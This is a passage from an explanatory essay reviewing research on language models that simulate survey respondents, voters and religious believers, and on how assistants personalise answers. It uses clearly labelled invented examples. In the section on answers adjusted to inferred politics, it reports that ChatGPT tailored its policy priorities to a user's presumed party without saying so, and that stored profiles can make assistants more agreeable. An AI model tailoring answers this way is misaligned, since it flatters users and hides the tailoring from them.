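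These numbers are more relevant to predicting people's circumstances than their beliefs. Only about 7 of the 183 withheld questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Many more were about migration, housing, employment or income, where one fact often follows from another. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but knowing someone's job still helps a lot in predicting their working hours. The survey also includes many refugees and recent migrants, and such large differences in circumstances probably make people easier to rank.

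The number of questions mattered more than how much people's answers to them varied. Kinzinger and Hartmann expected the questions with the most varied answers to be the most useful, but random selections of the same size worked just as well. Most of the improvement came from the first three quarters of the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann did not test choosing questions for their relevance to the one being predicted.

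Letting a model reason before it answered usually raised the correlation but did not consistently improve accuracy. So here too, the twins could become better at ranking people without getting closer to their actual answers.

### Simulated personalities are too consistent

Zhang and Ma did test whether the relevance of a person's earlier answers matters. They gave several models different selections of those answers and had the models fill in a questionnaire on the five main personality traits as that person. Answers closely related to the traits worked nearly as well as the full set, and occasionally better, while demographics alone did worse. The full set again worked best in a second dataset, collected during the COVID-19 pandemic.

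They then checked whether the simulated scores measured the same thing as the human ones. A personality questionnaire combines the answers to several questions into one trait score, assuming that each answer reflects the trait to a certain degree. Someone's answer about worrying, for example, reflects both their general anxiety and what is going on in their life. Scores from two groups are easier to compare if each question reflects the trait equally strongly in both groups, which psychologists call *metric invariance*.

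No combination of model and information passed the test. More than half of the questions differed significantly between people and twins, and the twins' answers often followed the underlying trait more closely than people's answers did. When given the richest information, the models usually sorted most questions under the right traits, but they did not reproduce the looser fit of people's answers.

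The simulations in Park and colleagues' data are also too consistent. On a standard scale where 1 means that answers to all the questions about a trait move together perfectly, participants scored 0.84, and simulations based on interviews, survey answers or both scored between 0.90 and 0.92. Park and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulations having less random noise in their answers. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because people also have real exceptions to their traits. For example, a person may be anxious in general but calm about money, and a twin that follows the trait too closely will miss this.

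Correcting the overall distribution of answers did not restore such exceptions. Zhang and Ma adjusted the twins' answers, partly at random, so that each option was about as common as among people. This consistently lowered the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones, as random draws do. A correction based on real answers from part of the sample brought the average trait scores close to the human ones but barely changed how well the twins ranked people on individual questions.

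## Political views that do not fit the party

People also hold political views that do not fit their party, and a simulated voter whose opinions all follow one party will miss them. Daniel, an invented voter, is a registered Democrat who opposes abortion, favours higher taxes on the rich and distrusts both parties. The percentages in this table, also invented, describe the Democrats in his district.

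| What we know about Daniel | Opposes abortion | Favours higher taxes on the rich | Distrusts both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is a Democrat | 20% | 85% | 30% |
| He also opposes abortion | known | 80% | 45% |
| He also favours higher taxes | known | known | 50% |

Daniel is a Democrat who opposes legal abortion, favours higher taxes and trusts neither party. The best guess from his party alone would be right about taxes and wrong about the other two. Knowing his view on abortion hardly changes the estimate for taxes, because most Democrats in this district who oppose abortion also want higher taxes. It does make it more likely that he distrusts both parties, and knowing his view on taxes as well raises that probability to 50%.

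A model could have the right figures for Democrats as a whole and still get the second row wrong. If it places people on a single line from left to right, Daniel's opposition to abortion moves him to the right, and the estimated probability that he favours higher taxes might fall from 85% to 40%. The estimate based on his party alone was correct, and adding a true fact about him made it wrong. Once Daniel also states his view on taxes, the model treats him as a moderate, although neither opinion is moderate.

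### How tightly opinions are bundled

Political scientists call this bundling *constraint*. The stronger the constraint, the better one opinion predicts the others. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. The models answered as people described by demographic traits.

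One of their measures is the share of variance on the first principal component. To calculate it, researchers put all the attitudes on a common scale and find the weighted sum that varies most from person to person. For American political attitudes, that sum usually resembles a left-right score. Its share of the total variance shows how much of people's disagreement a single score can describe. If every pair of *k* attitudes had the same positive correlation *r*, the share would be

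share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*

With 52 attitudes, a correlation of 0.1 gives a share of 12%, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 31%.

Their other measure, effective dependence, is based on the determinant of the table of correlations. The determinant is 1 when no attitudes are correlated and 0 when at least one attitude can be predicted exactly from the others. The measure also detects correlated opinions that do not follow the main left-right divide, such as a separate cluster of opinions about guns and policing.

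Barrie and Cerina found substantially more constraint among the simulated people than among the real ones, meaning that their views on different issues were more strongly correlated. A pollster could easily miss this, because a stronger correlation need not change the totals for any single question. Suppose abortion and taxes each divide the public in half. The share of people who give a liberal answer to one question and a conservative answer to the other is then (1 − *r*) ÷ 2, where *r* is the correlation between the two answers. At a correlation of 0.2, 40% of the public has mixed views. At 0.6, only 20% does, though both questions still split 50/50.

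Barrie and Cerina also measured the simulated answers along the dimensions they had found in the human data. The models put too much weight on the leading dimension and lacked much of the secondary structure. If a conservative answer scores +1 and a liberal one −1, Daniel's answers on abortion and taxes add up to 0, the same as for someone with no opinion on either. He stands out only on a second dimension, such as his abortion score minus his tax score, which is 2. A simulation without that dimension cannot distinguish him from a person who has no opinion.

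When Barrie and Cerina took the demographic traits into account, constraint fell far more among the simulated people than among the real ones. The method may partly explain this. If a model answers each question separately, only the description links its answers. Real people's opinions also go together for reasons that a list of traits leaves out, such as a union, a parish or a favourite radio host. Richer information about a person weakens the tie between opinions but doesn't remove it. Even with interviews and survey answers, the attitudes in Park and colleagues' simulations followed ideology too closely.

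### Party as a shortcut

In the draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) looked at which facts about a person drive a model's predictions. They had models play individual respondents and answer 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed more than 17,000 Americans. They then ran the same regressions on the real and simulated answers to compare how much weight each characteristic carried. The models relied heavily on party across all the issues, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately.

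No model matched individuals' answers more often than Claude 3 Haiku, which was right 72.1% of the time. The weakest of the 30 models was right 60.5% of the time. Shor and colleagues also report the proportionate reduction in error:

reduction = (baseline errors − model's errors) ÷ baseline errors

The baseline always gives the majority answer. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.346, so it avoided about a third of the baseline's errors. The two figures imply that the baseline was right only 57% of the time, which seems low for a set that includes lopsided questions, such as one on background checks for gun buyers. The baseline may have used the most common answer across all 30 questions combined instead of the majority answer to each. If so, the models' real advantage is smaller.

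Even the order of the facts in the prompt changed the estimates. Shor and colleagues shuffled the demographic and ideological information about 200 respondents 100 times and gave each version to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a typical issue, the highest and lowest estimates of support were nine or ten points apart. For a policy on abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, estimated support ranged from 21% to 41%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and most of the others in the study were small or inexpensive versions, so stronger models' estimates might vary less.

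### Labels or stated opinions

If party is a poor guide to Daniel's views, his stated opinions should be a better one. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, compared these two kinds of information using data from Debate.org, a website where people debated propositions and voted on which side they agreed with. The data cover 5,775 users from 2007 to 2018, each with at least five recorded positions.

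Malone and colleagues sorted each user's positions by date. The oldest 80%, an average of about 16 per user, could go into the prompt, and the models had to predict the rest. They removed earlier positions that closely resembled those to be predicted. Nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then predicted "agree" or "disagree" for 26,852 positions, using four levels of information.

The score is macro F1. For each answer, F1 is high only if most of the model's predictions of that answer are right and they also catch most of the real cases. Macro F1 averages the scores for "agree" and "disagree", and random guessing gets about 50. These are the averages for the nine models:

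| Subject | Nothing about the user | Demographics | Earlier positions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Economics | 49.0 | 57.0 | 55.8 | 58.2 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| All 23 subjects | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

In politics, demographics predicted people's views slightly better than their earlier positions did, and adding those positions to the demographics raised the score by only one point. When the nine models voted on each prediction, earlier positions did better, scoring 61.4 against 60.7 for demographics, and the two together scored 63.0. Malone and colleagues conclude that political and religious beliefs are closely tied to social identity, while tastes in sport and entertainment depend more on personal experience.

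But their "demographics" include political and religious ideology, where users had given it. One sample prompt describes a user as a libertarian and an agnostic. These labels already summarize what a person believes, so the comparison is between a person's own label and a collection of their opinions. It doesn't show that age, sex and income predict politics as well as stated opinions do.

The opinions also covered a wide range of topics. In the sample prompt, the model has to predict whether the user thinks God is needed to explain the universe. Two of the user's four listed positions concern religion, one concerns cryptids (legendary animals such as Bigfoot), and one concerns whether the X-Men would beat the Avengers. The models generally did worse when they had more than 50 earlier positions, perhaps because the relevant ones were harder to pick out.

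Opinions on related subjects seem to help more. They improved political predictions in the interview study, though that study used a much stronger model. The digital twins, which lacked such opinions, had weaker results on politics. Daniel's view on abortion should likewise help a model predict his view on stem-cell research more than it helps predict his view on tariffs.

No model in Malone and colleagues' study scored above 63.5 across all subjects. The researchers did not test how well a human reader would do with the same information, and some users may have voted for a side they didn't believe in, so nobody knows how much better the predictions could have been.

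### Wrong about the group, or wrong about the person

Polling companies that replace respondents with AI mostly want group totals. The Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could supply them. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. One of its chapters, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), found that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

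These are errors about groups, and they can differ sharply from errors about individuals. Suppose 70 of 100 Republicans support a policy and 30 oppose it. A model that predicts support for all 100 overstates the group's support by 30 points. It is right about 70 people and wrong about all 30 who disagree with their party. A model that instead assigns opposition to 30 people at random gets the total exactly right, but is right about only 58 people on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The nearly universal answers in Pew's test are therefore a serious fault in a poll, but a system that makes the best available guess about each person could produce them.

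Shor and colleagues' results also show why an accurate overall total is weak evidence of accuracy within each party. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of support were off by an average of 10 points for all respondents, but by 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. The overall error can be that much smaller only if errors in different groups partly cancel. Every model they compared by party had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats. For GPT-4.1 nano, the median error was 24 points for Republicans and 8 for Democrats.

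Rare combinations of party and race are another problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans (27 points) than for white Republicans (29 points). But it correctly predicted the majority position of Black Republicans on only half the questions, compared with 83% for white Republicans. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so its own figures for them are also less certain.

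The direction of the errors depends on the system. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested one called THESEUS, which came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Its estimates were off by 6.6 points overall, but by 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. It pulled every group towards a 50/50 split, whereas Pew found exaggerated differences. Going from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a bias that all the simulated people share. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

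Better models may correct some of these errors. But Courtney Kennedy, who leads Pew Research Center's work on survey methods, argues in its *Q&A* on the future of polling that polls exist to give people a voice, which an accurate imitation would not do. Daniel might reasonably object to a poll that never asked him, even if it recorded his views correctly.

### Answers adjusted to a user's inferred politics

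When Daniel uses a chatbot himself, the model may adjust its answers to fit politics he has never stated. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested this with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They invented two users with opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. One held views typical of Republican voters and the other held views typical of Democrats, but neither named a party. A neutral user gave no opinions.

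The researchers either typed the opinions into ChatGPT's custom instructions, a settings box for things the user wants it to take into account, or discussed the subjects until ChatGPT saved the opinions to its memory. Repeating the statements up to ten times did not get them saved, so the researchers began giving reasons and answering ChatGPT's questions. ChatGPT then saved the Democratic user's support for diversity programmes at the first attempt. It had still not saved the Republican user's opposition after 20 messages, in which it kept offering counterarguments, and the researchers had to tell it to remember.

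They then asked each version eight questions in new conversations. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested to the Republican user with custom instructions that the country finish physical border barriers where needed, admit immigrants on merit and set term limits for Congress. The Democratic user's list included automatic voter registration, an end to gerrymandering and investment in clean energy. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes and secure borders to the Republican user, and universal education and action on climate change to the Democratic user.

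The adjustment to the user's politics appeared mainly when a question asked for priorities. Scientific news was mostly the same for everyone, the choice of general news showed no link to politics, and answers about the effects of climate change were broadly similar.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured the overlap in wording between two answers by dividing the number of distinct words the answers share by the number that appear in either. With custom instructions, the neutral user's answers had an average overlap of 0.32 with the Democratic user's and 0.26 with the Republican user's. The researchers take this as support for earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left by default. This support is weak because they asked most questions only once per version and did not measure how much the answers vary when nothing about the user changes. The two sets of answers for the same Republican opinions,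 one using memory and the other custom instructions, overlapped by only 0.23, slightly less than the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic answers.

The differences in content are more convincing because they repeatedly followed party lines. None of the four opinions concerned immigration, climate change or church. ChatGPT seems to have inferred a party, or something close to one, and filled in other views to match. Border security may be a good guess for many people who hold all four Republican opinions, but these users were invented from party stereotypes, so no real person's other views could prove the guess wrong. The researchers also gave neither user a mixed set of opinions, which a test of Daniel's case would need.

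Even when a model guesses a user's political views correctly, that may not be a reason to change its answer. Someone who asks for three ways to improve America is not asking to hear their own opinions repeated, and if they get only their party's priorities, they may never learn that the answer was tailored. Stored profiles can also make an assistant more likely to agree with its user, which is a problem even when the profile is accurate.

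### The same identity, conveyed in different ways

If an assistant were responding to the person, it should matter little how it learned who they are. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested this for gender, race and age. They conveyed each identity to seven models through six cues:

- a typical name, given either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions)
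- an explicit statement such as the user's age, in either of the same two places
- an earlier conversation, either written by a real person from that group or generated by a language model

The models then answered 1,666 questions, which included requests for medical and legal advice, political questions with a liberal and a conservative answer, and requests for help writing about political issues. The study collected more than 10 million responses.

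On average, the answers for a given identity were strongly correlated across cues. But the differences between identities changed with the cue, enough to alter a study's conclusions about bias. In one example, Gemma 3 answered "yes" to a health question when it had no information about the user. When the user's message stated their gender, it answered "no" for women, men and non-binary people. When it had only a name, it answered "yes" for men and "no" for women and non-binary people. When the cue was earlier conversations, it answered "yes" for all three groups.

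Explicit statements generally produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues. Real users seldom state their race or gender to a chatbot, so experiments that rely on such statements may overstate how much the answers change for ordinary users. No single cue reliably reproduced the effect of real conversations, and the best substitute depended on the task and the identity.

Weeber and colleagues did not test party or ideology as identities, but the ChatGPT experiment suggests a similar problem in politics. The Republican user's plan for improving America included border barriers when the user's four opinions were in custom instructions, but emphasised shared national identity, local businesses and less corruption when they were in memory. Some of this difference may be due to chance or to ChatGPT saving summaries that differed from the original statements. But the user held the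 same opinions in both cases, so neither plan can be treated as simply what those opinions imply.

A better test would use two Democrats who disagree about abortion but both want higher taxes on the rich. An assistant that adjusted to the person would treat them differently when they asked about abortion and alike when they asked about taxes. If it treated them alike on both, it would be adjusting to the party. If it treated the abortion opponent as more conservative on taxes too, it would repeat the mistake of the model that placed Daniel on a single left-right line.

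## Religion in everyday answers and in simulated believers

A religious affiliation, like a political party, covers people who differ widely. Ruth, Maria and Joe are all Catholics in their late sixties. Ruth goes to Mass every week and bases her support for refugees on the Gospel of Matthew. Joe goes just as often, but mainly because his wife sings in the choir, and he doubts that there is an afterlife. Maria has not been inside a church for years, but she prays before every difficult decision. Adding church attendance to the label "Catholic" would group Ruth with Joe and separate them from Maria, although Maria relies on her faith more than Joe does.

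A denomination is only a rough guide to four separate facts about a person: what they believe, how often they worship, how much their religion matters to them and whether they use it in daily decisions. If Ruth, Joe and Maria each asked an assistant how to forgive a brother, Ruth might want a passage from scripture, Joe practical advice and Maria a prayer.

An assistant can fail religious users by leaving religion out of an answer where it would have helped, by favouring some religions over others, or by answering a person as if they were a typical member of their religion. Fixing one of these failures can cause another. An assistant that recommended the rosary to every Catholic would never leave religion out, but it would treat a Catholic who has no use for the rosary as a typical one.

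### How often models mention religion

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) introduces the AllFaith benchmark, which tests how often models leave religion out of their answers to everyday questions. Its 150 questions cover topics such as forgiveness, marriage, addiction and honesty without mentioning religion; one is whether it is okay for friends to lie to each other. The researchers put each question once to 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each answer referred to any religious idea, practice or leader, counting even a passing mention. On average, 8.4% of answers did, or about one in twelve.

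In one example, a user had made many mistakes in the past year and asked what to do. GPT-5.4 suggested sorting the mistakes into those the user could fix, those that called for an apology and those nobody could change. The answer didn't mention confession, repentance or absolution. It did suggest talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others, but still received a zero, so the scoring was slightly stricter than the researchers describe.

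The rate of 0.084 comes from questions chosen in two rounds of selection, so it does not estimate how often models mention religion when people ask for advice. Most of the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers used language models to search these for questions whose answers would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. They then added questions from religious sources, which brought the pool to 343, and kept the 150 with the largest mismatch between what people expected and what models did.

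Selecting questions for mismatch can greatly lower a score. Suppose people expect religion equally often on 300 questions, and models always mention it on half of them and never on the other half. Keeping the 150 questions where models fall furthest short of people's expectations would give the models a score of 0, even though they mentioned religion on half of the original 300.

The human expectations came from a survey of 1,125 Americans. For ten questions each, they rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was about 3, or "maybe". But they were asked to imagine a conversation "between two ordinary people", not one with an AI system. The instructions also described the questions as "ethical, moral or religious", which may have made people think of religion. The ratings also don't show whether people wanted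 religion mentioned, since someone can expect a friend to bring up God without wanting it.

Wingate and colleagues accept that expectations and behaviour are not directly comparable, so they also checked whether models mentioned religion more on the questions where people expected it more. Across all 343 questions, the correlation was only 0.257. This is better evidence than the rate of 0.084 because it does not depend on the final selection or on the two scales having the same meaning. However, human ratings differed little between topics, so the models had less of a pattern to match.

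The models also had no information about who was asking, so the benchmark measures whether generic answers omit religion. It cannot show whether a model would answer Ruth differently if she mentioned her parish, and Wingate and colleagues leave that question to future work. Their survey suggests the question matters, because people who described themselves as more religious expected more references to religion, though non-religious participants still gave moderate ratings.

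### The conflicting results on grief

Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion as a subject for philosophy, mentioning it more readily in response to abstract questions about death or truth than practical ones about marriage, addiction or grief. Their results do not consistently support this. The results section lists grief and happiness among the themes with higher rates of religious mentions, and meaning and purpose among those with lower rates. The discussion section lists grief and happiness among the topics with the lowest rates.

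The two sections use different names for the topics, so they may describe different sets of questions, perhaps the final 150 and the full pool of 343. If so, the selection could have caused the reversal, because removing many abstract questions on which models mentioned religion would lower the rate for abstract themes. The paper does not explain the difference, and the final benchmark has only ten questions on grief and supporting others, so it is poor evidence that models are especially unlikely to mention religion to bereaved people.

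### Whether an assistant should bring religion up

There is a good case for secular defaults. A model with no information about a user cannot determine which religion they follow, if any. Catholics were the largest religious group in the AllFaith survey, at 21.9%, and another 18.3% had no particular religion, so advice from any one tradition would have been wrong for most participants. Unrequested religious advice can also feel like an attempt to convert the user. Some questions also have a factual answer. Most people who ask "How old is the universe?", a question in the benchmark, probably want the number, but the researchers criticize GPT-5.4 for answering 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation narratives.

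Users who want a religious answer can also ask for one. In *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, Graham and Noble (2026) tested 46 models for the evangelical organisation Évangile 21 and found that scores on ethical questions changed significantly when the prompt included the words "according to Christianity". They call prompt-writing an urgent skill for users to learn.

However, a secular answer is not always neutral. An assistant that recommends a therapist but not a priest is choosing between two sources of help, and roughly three quarters of the world's people identify with a religion. A grieving or ashamed user may not think to reword the prompt. As in Castro and colleagues' model of writing with an assistant, the people whom the default fits worst also have to make the most effort to change it. In the co-writing experiments, suggestions influenced which ideas people considered, and an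 assistant that never mentions prayer could similarly make users less likely to consider it.

The omission does not seem to be deliberate policy. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the documents where OpenAI and Anthropic set out how their models should behave. They suggest that an assistant could present religion as one possible source of help, or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective.

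Asking is the better option for personal advice, because Ruth, Joe and Maria could each give a different answer. A list of what several religions teach about forgiveness would avoid favouring one religion but might not help any of the three people. Graham and Noble likewise consider pluralism an unhelpful default for basic questions of theology and ethics. Adding "according to Christianity" to her question would not solve the problem for Maria, because she would be asking for a typical Christian answer. An assistant could remember her preference once she had explained it, though some privacy laws restrict storing religious information.

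### Advice on changing religion

In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on AllFaith, looked for unequal treatment in advice about conversion. They chose 14 positions: Catholic, evangelical Protestant, mainline Protestant, Sunni, Shiite, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh, Jewish, Bahá'í, Latter-day Saint, Jehovah's Witness, atheist and agnostic. There are 182 possible changes from one position to another. For each one, a simulated user told 20 models that they had held the first position all their life, now felt drawn to the second, and wanted the model's thoughts.

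GPT-5.4 scored the 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). To check its scores, six people rated 28 of the replies. GPT-5.4 came within one point of their consensus 88% of the time. The researchers then calculated

preference for a religion = average score for joining it − average score for leaving it

If replies about joining a religion averaged 5 and replies about leaving it averaged 4, the preference would be 1. A model that encouraged or discouraged every change equally would have a preference of 0 for every religion.

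None of the 20 models was fully even-handed. On average, their answers most favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and least favoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds of support for joining the Jehovah's Witnesses were 67% lower than for joining the Catholic Church, and the odds of support for leaving were 58% higher. The odds of support for leaving atheism were about twice those for leaving Catholicism.

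A user of any one model would see something different from these averages. Buddhism was treated even-handedly on average only because GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured it. For nine of the 14 positions, at most three quarters of the models leaned the same way. Grok 4.20 was the most uneven, and it favoured atheism and agnosticism, which several others disfavoured. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion in general, while the others tended to encourage it. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that post-training causes much of this, because differences between models accounted for over a third of the variation in scores.

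Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that an uneven score is not necessarily a sign of bias. Some religions do not seek or accept converts, and some demand far more of their members than others. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report high psychological costs of leaving. If that is accurate, a model that left it out to keep its scores even would serve the user badly. Equal treatment means applying the same standard to each religion, which need not produce the same score. The study did not check whether the warnings were true or whether models left out comparable facts about the religions they favoured.

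Like AllFaith, the test gave the models almost no information about the person. Given only that a user was a lifelong Catholic who felt drawn to Buddhism, Claude Sonnet 4.6 addressed the doubts of a typical convert. It replied that "many people romanticize Buddhism" and asked whether the user had explored Catholic contemplative traditions. That question might be useful to Joe, but it would be an odd one for someone who had found Buddhism through years of silent Catholic retreats.

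### What a religious label brings with it

A religious label can also prompt assumptions unrelated to faith. *StereoTales* (2026), a multilingual study of stereotypes, found that models attached more harmful traits to Christians in seven languages where Christianity is the default religion than in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Most of those traits concerned poverty and foreign origin rather than belief. The study attributes this to the models associating "Christian" with a particular population, such as immigrants from Latin America. Mentioning a church might therefore lead a model to make assumptions about the user's income.

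That could matter when someone asks for help with a budget or a pension. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a paper on financial advice, warns that religious bias can affect how a model phrases its answer even in settings that should be neutral. Ruth may want her savings to avoid certain industries on moral grounds, but if she has said only that she is Catholic, the assistant can't know whether she does.

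### Simulating a particular believer

Substitution should become less common as a model learns more about a person. In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this with 480 people from 12 countries who had answered the World Values Survey, which covers religion, ethics, politics and other subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to read the answers as a sociologist would, first summarised each person's answers on each subject. A model then received these summaries as a profile and filled in the survey as that person.

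When the profile covered the person's religious answers, the simulated respondent got 98.1% of the questions on religious values right. This mostly tests whether information survives being summarised. Without the religious part, accuracy fell to 68.0%, even though the profile still described the person's ethics, politics, trust and demographics at length. The test was also lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it fell in the same part of the scale as the real answer, and the rest of the profile may have contained clues to religion, such as church membership.

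Some of the 68.0% accuracy probably reflects consensus rather than information about a particular believer. Accuracy ranged from 42.9% in Japan to 83.2% in Egypt, and across subjects and countries it was generally higher where people agreed with one another. *ExpertIVS* compares its profiles with other ways of describing the same people, but not with the most common answer in each country, so the 68.0% figure does not show how much the model captured about individuals.

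When the model was given a plain list of statements drawn from the same survey answers as the summaries, its accuracy on religious values was 59.3%, almost nine points lower than with the summaries. The gap was largest in the United States, where accuracy was 44.2% with the list and 70.0% with the summaries. In Egypt, the list did slightly better. Since both profiles came from the same answers, the model could have avoided some of its errors with the list by making better use of the information it already had.

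Wang and colleagues also had the simulated people debate one another, on immigration and on local versus universal values. Other models rated how faithfully the simulations reproduced each person's values and style of speech. The simulations scored 92 and 84 out of 100 on values in the two debates, but only about 50 and 47 on style. Wang and colleagues say the simulated people often fell back on standard written prose. A model could therefore give Ruth's position on refugees without sounding like someone who argues from the Gospels. The researchers add that safety training may prevent models from faithfully simulating people with extreme ethical views.

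### One question about the power of churches

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, report results on what they call religious stance. Their test used a single question, which asked 500 survey respondents whether churches and religious organisations have too much or too little power. The answer is weak evidence of a person's faith, because a committed atheist and a devout Baptist who wants to keep church and state apart could both answer "far too much".

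Without any information about the respondents, all 11 models gave an unrealistic spread of answers. Matching the real distribution would have required changing 54% of GPT-4.1's answers and 17% of those from the best model, a version of Qwen3.

The researchers then added facts about each person, up to about 80, including answers to other questions. The table shows how much the full profile raised individual accuracy, as a percentage of the accuracy with no profile. It combines the step-by-step changes that the study reports.

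| Model | Power of churches | Preferred party in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% | 230% |

The gains on party look larger partly because the models started from a low level. With no profile, Qwen3-235B chose the right party out of nine only 12.5% of the time. The profiles still helped on both questions, and most of the improvement on churches came before the models had seen two thirds of the facts.

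More information did not help every model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to become less accurate on the question about churches as the profile grew. For party and immigration, accuracy followed how informative the facts were more closely than how many there were, but on average this was not true for religion. Wang and colleagues suggest that facts that are useful separately may confuse a model when it has to combine them. A profile of Joe would pose this difficulty, because his weekly attendance and his doubts about an afterlife point in opposite directions.

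Neither study tested whether a model can tell apart two believers with the same denomination and the same attendance. The interview study of 1,052 Americans did not settle this either, because its demographic prompt left out religion. None of the three examined how people use their faith in a decision, which is where Ruth, Joe and Maria differ most.

### Invented people without Muslims or Jews

When models invent people instead of simulating real ones, they can leave out whole religions. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to imagine the person behind each one, including that person's religion. Ten repetitions produced 8,260 personas per model. None of the personas was Muslim or Jewish. If 1% had been Muslim, each model would have produced about 83 Muslim personas.

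| Model | Agnostic | Christian | Atheist | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.1% | 3.8% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 12.9% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.9% | 61.2% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.2% | 76.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The result has a narrow scope. All five models are from 2024 or earlier, the questionnaires were in English, and the personas lived mostly in large American cities. GPT-4o, not real people, had generated the questionnaire answers in an earlier study. The models were not asked to produce a representative population. Each time, they had to guess one person's religion from answers about mood and sociability. The most common religion in a model's training data is a reasonable guess for one person, but repeating it 8,260 times leaves out every religious minority.

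In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models mostly described people as Christian or unaffiliated, and rarely or never as Hindu, Jewish or Muslim. The favoured religion depends on the setting. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) found that Hindus were heavily overrepresented, relative to their share of the population, in AI-written stories about rituals in four Indian states. Asking for more diversity did not remove the imbalance in three states. In the fourth, Odisha, it added tribal religions but few Muslims.

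Amidei and colleagues also changed the questionnaires to give every persona the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists link to aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of Christians among Llama 3.1 70B's personas fell from 61% to zero, and the share of atheists rose from 2% to 80%. Real people who score higher on this trait do tend to be less religious, but the model exaggerated that tendency, leaving no personas who were both Christian and high in psychoticism.

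## Letting an AI agent choose for a person

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as ordering groceries, booking a restaurant or picking a film, instead of only answering questions. When a simulated respondent gets Ruth's tastes wrong, the result is an error in a dataset, but an agent that makes the same mistake might pick a film she doesn't enjoy.

An agent that knows nothing about its user tends to choose a popular option. In an informal test published by Salon (2025), ChatGPT recommended a Baskin-Robbins ice cream flavour to 100 supposedly different customers, and 96 times it named one of the two most popular flavours. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of what happens when agents are given information about the user. The agents then favoured popular items less, but the information usually also narrowed the range of things they picked for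 that person.

### Distinctiveness and diversity

Distinctiveness is how much a person's choices differ from other people's. Matz and colleagues measure it by how unpopular the chosen items are. Diversity is how varied one person's choices are. The table shows four films Ruth might choose for herself and four that each of two agents might choose for her. The invented number after each film is how many people in 100 would choose it.

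| | Films | Median popularity | Spread across genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | *Titanic* (60), *Paddington 2* (30), *Free Solo* (10), *Of Gods and Men* (4) | 20 | 1 |
| Generic agent | *Titanic* (60), *Home Alone* (50), *The Godfather* (50), *March of the Penguins* (20) | 50 | 1 |
| Personalised agent | *The Mission* (8), *Silence* (6), *Of Gods and Men* (4), *Into Great Silence* (1) | 5 | 0.41 |

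The last column uses one of the studies' measures of diversity, normalised entropy:

spread = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ ÷ log₂ *k*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the list in genre *i*, and *k* is the number of genres available, here four. Ruth's list has one romance, one comedy, one documentary and one drama, so its spread is 1, the maximum. The generic agent's list also has one of each, so it is just as diverse, but it is much less distinctive. The personalised agent chose three dramas and a documentary, all about monks or missionaries. Its list is more distinctive than Ruth's and much less diverse.

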